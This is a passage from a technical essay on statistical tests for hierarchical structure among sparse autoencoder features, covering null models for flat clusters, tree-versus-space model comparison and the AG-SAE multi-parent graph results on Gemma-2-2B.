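| Relative δ | Calculated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative δ, largest over 50,000 random quadruples | Expected | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Triangles whose two larger angles differ by less than 2° | Expected | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| Triangles whose shortest side is at least 5% shorter than the middle one | Calculated | 27% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Cophenetic correlation | Calculated | 1 | 1 | Undefined |
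| Cophenetic correlation | Expected | 0.97 | 0.94 | About 0.1 |
| Average quartet score, random quadruples | Expected | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Average quartet score, four different clusters | Expected | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inner edge ÷ average distance, four different clusters | Expected | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Quadruples in which ab + cd is the smallest sum | Expected | Nearly 100% | 33% | 33% |

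The gap between the nested and flat sets in the row for short-sided triangles depends on the threshold. At 15%, both sets score 2.7%, because a side of 1.265 is only 11% shorter than one of 1.414. And ten flat clusters of 100 would score 27% at either threshold.

### How weak the groups can be

The groups get harder to detect as the cosine between their subgroups falls. These are expected values for the same draw of four features, with the cosine inside subgroups kept at 0.5:

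| Cosine within a group | Distance within a group | ab + cd is the smallest sum | Average quartet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.265 | Nearly 100% | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.342 | 99% | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 1.378 | 81% | 0.44 |
| 0.02 | 1.400 | 54% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.414 | 33% | 0.50 |

At a cosine of 0.02, the quartet score is no different from noise, but the correct pairing still has the smallest sum far more often than chance. The score is less sensitive because it ignores which pairing has the smallest sum. If the analyst has group labels from another source, such as WordNet, counting how often the pairing predicted by the labels has the smallest sum works better.

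The analyst can also reduce noise by replacing each distance between two features with the mean distance between their subgroups. With ten features per subgroup, this cuts the noise by about 45% and raises the 81% in the table to about 97%. Larger subgroups can't cut the noise by more than half, because the features in a subgroup share a centre, and the random overlap between two centres does not average out.

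Uneven variance, by contrast, makes the correct pairing harder to detect because it reduces the effective number of dimensions. With only 42 effective dimensions, random cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Even with a cosine of 0.2 within groups, the correct pairing would then have the smallest sum only about 63% of the time.

### Searching for groups without labels

Without labels, the analyst has to find the groups in the same data used for the test, which biases the test. Suppose the analyst treats each of the 100 flat clusters and its nearest neighbour as a group. Each cluster has 99 possible neighbours, so the nearest one is about 2.5 standard deviations closer than average. In quadruples from these groups, ab + cd is the smallest sum about 63% of the time, although the data have no real groups.

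Holding out features does not solve this, because if two cluster centres happen to be slightly close, that affects every feature in both clusters, including the held-out ones. If the analyst finds the neighbours with half of each cluster's features and tests the other half, the rate drops only to about 56%.

The right null for this test is therefore a set of flat clusters rather than a single Gaussian cloud. One way to make it is to subtract each cluster's average from its features, add a random vector of the same length as that average, and scale the results to unit length. This roughly preserves the size and tightness of every cluster but removes any relation between clusters. The analyst then repeats the whole search for groups on each null dataset.

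The new centres need a realistic spread. If the real centres vary mostly along a few axes, some will be close by chance more often than isotropic random centres, and the real data will seem to have groups. Drawing the new centres from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real ones avoids this, but can also hide real groups.

### Comparing a tree with a plane

Rejecting flat clusters still leaves structures other than nested groups, such as points spread smoothly over a surface. Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll (1982), in *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, compared spatial and tree models of the kind of similarity data that psychologists collect. They generated artificial distances from either a plane or a tree, added noise, and fitted both models to each dataset, using the program KYST to fit a plane and ADDTREE to fit a tree whose leaves can be at different depths.

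The correct model fitted better at every noise level. The two programs were about equally good at fitting data of their own kind, so neither had a built-in advantage. This is plausible because both models have $2n-3$ free parameters. That is the number of edge lengths in a tree with $n$ leaves and only two-way splits. For $n$ points in a plane, there are $2n$ coordinates, minus three because shifts and rotations leave the distances unchanged.

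Two simpler properties of the distances also helped to distinguish trees from planes. One was their skewness, which is negative when a few distances are much shorter than the rest. The other was the proportion of elongated triangles, which measures departures from the ultrametric inequality. When Pruzansky and colleagues applied both programs to about twenty real datasets, most of them clearly favoured one model over the other.

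For the artificial features, skewness is about −3.7 for the nested groups, −8.5 for the flat clusters and 0 for the random directions. Points spread evenly over a square have a skewness of +0.18. A strongly negative value is therefore evidence against a plane, but it can't distinguish nested groups from flat clusters, because the flat clusters' skewness is even more negative.

Testing triangles has the same limitation. Here, a triangle counts as elongated if its middle side is closer in length to its longest side than to its shortest. In the nested set, 64% of triangles are elongated, compared with 51% in the flat set and 50% in the random set. Larger flat clusters would raise the proportion without any nesting.

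A plane is only one possible spatial model for learned features. A space with more dimensions fits better simply because it has more coordinates, so comparing it with a tree requires a penalty for the extra parameters or a test on held-out distances.

### Scoring trees, rings and grids on the same data

Some data suit neither a tree nor a plane. In 2008, Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a method that scores several forms, including trees, rings, chains and grids, on the same data. As Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2018), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, explain, the method looks for the graph $S$ with the highest probability given the data $D$:

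$$P(S \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid S)\,\sum_F P(S \mid F)\,P(F).$$

$F$ is a form, such as a tree or a ring, and $P(S \mid F)$ is zero for any graph $S$ that breaks that form's rules. In a ring, for example, every node must have exactly two neighbours. Each item belongs to one node of the graph, and $P(D \mid S)$ is high if neighbouring items have similar properties. Unlike clustering, the method can reject a tree. It selected a tree for animals but a ring for colours.

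The unit square shows why it helps to compare trees with other structures. Its squared distances are 1 along each side and 2 along each diagonal, so a ring of four edges of length 1 fits them perfectly. The tree that minimises the squared error gets four of the six distances wrong by 0.5 each. Someone who fitted only trees would see a moderate error and might blame noise. The ring is also a two-by-two grid, with one property, such as rank or sex, along each axis.

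The 2008 method can only choose among the forms that it starts with. Lake and colleagues point out that an evolutionary tree captures the genetic similarity of animals, but people also group animals by habitat, size and whether they are predators or prey, and these properties cut across the branches. Their alternative allows any graph and penalises the number of edges:

$$\sum_i \log P(f_i \mid S) \;-\; \beta \times (\text{number of edges}),$$

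where $f_i$ holds the values of one property for all the items. They usually set β to 6, so an extra edge has to make the data at least $e^6$, or about 400, times more probable.

They tested it on artificial data with 1,000 properties per graph and ran the search ten times for each. When several items could share a node, it recovered flat clusters, a ring, a tree and a ring of trees in every run. Its few mistakes on a grid and some other graphs were mostly unnecessary splits of a node. It also tended to merge items at the ends of chains, because that used one fewer edge. On 33 animals described by 102 properties, it found a structure similar to the one the 2008 method found, although it wasn't set to look for a tree.

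An analyst could apply this score to the averages of feature clusters by treating each of the 2,304 coordinates as a property. In the artificial data, adding an edge between two clusters, considered one pair at a time, would improve the score if the group cosine were above about 0.04. Only about one of the 4,950 pairs of flat clusters would exceed that threshold by chance. But real coordinates are not independent, so the analyst would need to calibrate β on flat null data. Lake and colleagues know of no general procedure for choosing β. Their search is also slow and does not always find the best graph, which is a reason to use cluster averages instead of a full dictionary.

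### Clusters in the decoder directions of Gemma-2-2B

Decoder directions of real SAEs do cluster. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) examined an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They first clustered the features using only which ones were active in the same 256-token blocks across 50,000 documents. They then clustered the features by the cosines between their decoder directions and measured how well the two clusterings agreed.

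The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that for randomly permuted cluster labels. In a second test, a classifier predicted a feature's co-occurrence cluster from its decoder direction, with accuracy 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions. So features that are active in the same documents tend to have similar directions. But flat clusters would also pass both tests, because in both random baselines the decoder directions have no clusters that match the co-occurrence clusters.

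With two clusters, one contained mostly code and mathematics features and the other mostly English text. With three, the English cluster split into short messages and dialogue in one cluster and scientific papers in another. The method did not force the smaller clusters to fit inside the larger ones, so the split could reflect nesting. But three equally distant flat clusters would produce the same pattern, because dividing them into two would put two of them together. Comparing the distances between the three clusters with those in flat null data would be more informative.

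Li and colleagues also found that the variance of the decoder directions falls roughly as a power law across successive principal axes. Over the 100 axes with the most variance, the slope was −0.47 at layer 12, but only about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. An isotropic Gaussian would have a much flatter spectrum.

A power-law spectrum does not require a hierarchy either. If flat clusters have perpendicular centres, the variance along each centre is proportional to the number of features in that cluster, so clusters whose sizes follow a power law produce a power-law spectrum.

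The slope is still useful for planning a test. If it were −0.47 across all 2,304 axes, the effective number of dimensions would be about 1,200. Random cosines would then vary about 37% more than in the artificial datasets, and groups would have to be correspondingly stronger for the test to have the same power.

To measure clustering beyond the overall spread, Li and colleagues compared the entropy of the decoder directions to that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. They report strong clustering, especially in the middle layers. Their measure should be larger for more clustered data, but they describe it as lower in the middle layers, so the comparison between layers is unclear. The measure also can't distinguish flat clusters from nested ones, because both have lower entropy than the Gaussian.

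Parallelograms would be evidence against a pure tree, but a search for them among SAE decoder directions found mostly noise. In the model's own activations, differences in word length obscured relations such as the one between a country and its capital. After a projection removed such distractions, the difference vectors between paired words formed much tighter clusters. The projection uses the known relations to decide what to keep, so some of the improvement is built in, but the result shows that an irrelevant property can hide a grid-like structure.

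### Features with several parents

A concept can also belong to more than one branch. In *Extended Similarity Trees*, Corter and Tversky (1986) represented such overlapping clusters by adding marked segments to a tree. For example, a tree that separates *king* and *queen* from *man* and *woman* could have marks on the branches of *queen* and *woman* to show that both are female.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, applied a related idea to SAEs. Their adaptive graph SAE, or AG-SAE, lets each feature have no parent, one parent or several. It evaluates a possible set of parents as a whole, in four steps:

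1. All the parents must be active on at least 40% of the tokens where the child is active.
2. The parents' combined contribution must resemble the child's contribution.
3. The full set must do this better than any smaller subset and any other set of the same size among the candidates.
4. Adding the child must improve the reconstruction beyond what the parents achieve.

AG-SAE then adds the best sets one at a time, rejecting any that would create a loop. It adjusts the SAE using the resulting graph, rebuilds the graph, and repeats until the SAE and the graph are stable.

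The second step determines what counts as a parent. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|z_c d_c - \sum_{p} z_p d_p\big\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|z_c d_c\|^2},$$

where $z$ is a feature's strength, $d$ is its unit-length decoder direction, $c$ is the child, the sum runs over the parents, and the averages cover tokens where the child is active. For a single parent that is always as strong as the child, this equals $2\cos\theta - 1$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. The cosine therefore has to exceed about 0.5. If *owl* added a direction perpendicular to *bird*, AG-SAE would find no relation between them, however consistently they were active together.

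### Recovering a planted graph

Shen and colleagues first tested AG-SAE on artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A child could be active only when all its parents were. These are the numbers of features for which each method found exactly the right parents:

| Method | No parent (of 8) | One parent (of 8) | Two parents (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
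| AG-SAE | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| HSAE | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Tree SAE | 6 | 2 | 0 |

HSAE is another SAE that gives each feature at most one parent (it is not the H-SAE that Grandien and colleagues examined). Neither it nor Tree SAE can represent two parents, so their zeros in the last column were inevitable. Their low scores for single parents are more informative. HSAE recovered 23 of the 24 feature directions but still assigned most parents incorrectly, so finding the right features does not guarantee the right hierarchy.

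AG-SAE also rejected all 32 false relations that Shen and colleagues had prepared. Four of them linked features that were only correlated, 12 linked a feature to a more distant ancestor, and 16 left out one of two true parents.

The artificial data suited the method in two ways. They had as many dimensions as features, whereas a real SAE has many more features than dimensions. The directions of related features were correlated, which is what AG-SAE's second step looks for. Eight of the features had no parents, but Shen and colleagues do not report a test on data with no hierarchy.

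### The graph in Gemma-2-2B

For the real model, Shen and colleagues trained four dictionaries on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with 30,720 features in total. The final graph contained:

| Type of feature | Number | Share of active features |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated, with no parents or children | 19,912 | 64.8% |
| Children but no parents | 3,715 | 12.1% |
| One parent | 5,421 | 17.6% |
| Two or three parents | 1,670 | 5.4% |

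Of the 7,091 features with parents, 23.6% had more than one parent. The share was similar on biomedical text (24.8%) and higher in the language model Qwen3.5-2B-Base (32.8%). The method allows at most three parents per feature, so any further parents would go undetected.

One example is a feature for references to an appellant in a lawsuit. It has three parents, which respond to appellate language, to forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and to terms for parties in litigation. The child was active on 484 tokens, and all three parents were active on 442 of them. The three parents were active together on only six other tokens, so the child is almost exactly their intersection. Together they explained 55% of the child's contribution on new text, compared with 45% for the best pair and 25% for the best single parent. A tree allows each feature only one parent, so it would have to drop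 two of these links. Shen and colleagues chose the example for its readable vocabulary, so it may not be typical.

They also checked 1,600 links (each a child with its full set of parents) in three ways. The parents had to predict the child on new text better than competing sets, the child had to add something to the reconstruction, and a language model had to judge the relation meaningful without knowing which method had produced it. Other methods went through the same checks, with 800 links for those that allow only one parent:

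| Method | Judged meaningful, one parent | Judged meaningful, several parents | Passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Ordinary SAEs with links added after training | 69% | 58% | 41% |
| HSAE | 57% | – | 51% |
| Tree SAE | 23% | – | 19% |

The language model's judgement is the most independent of the three checks, because the other two closely resemble AG-SAE's rules for selecting parents. By that judgement alone, AG-SAE leads ordinary SAEs by 8 percentage points for single parents and 17 for multiple parents. The low rate for Tree SAE suggests that the model did not accept every pair, but testing it on shuffled parents would have shown how often it accepts wrong ones.

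Part of the graph also comes from training. AG-SAE's loss rewards features for fitting their assigned parents, and the number of features with parents rose from 3,125 in the first graph to 7,091 in the last. The share with several parents hardly changed, from 25.0% to 23.6%, so the loss does not seem to have created the tendency to have more than one parent. Retraining on activations without a hierarchy would show how many links the method finds in such data.

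Only 0.33% of the parent–child edges, or about 30 of roughly 9,200, connect features in the same dictionary, although the method allows such edges. The four dictionaries range from 2,048 to 16,384 features, and each reconstructs the activations independently. About 72% of the edges go from a smaller dictionary to a larger one, and 28% go from a larger to a smaller. The scarcity of edges within a dictionary fits Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary does not keep a strict parent and child as separate features. It may also reflect the second step, since there is little benefit in features of the same dictionary duplicating each other's directions. A tree test on the decoder directions of one of these dictionaries would therefore miss nearly all of the hierarchy that AG-SAE found.
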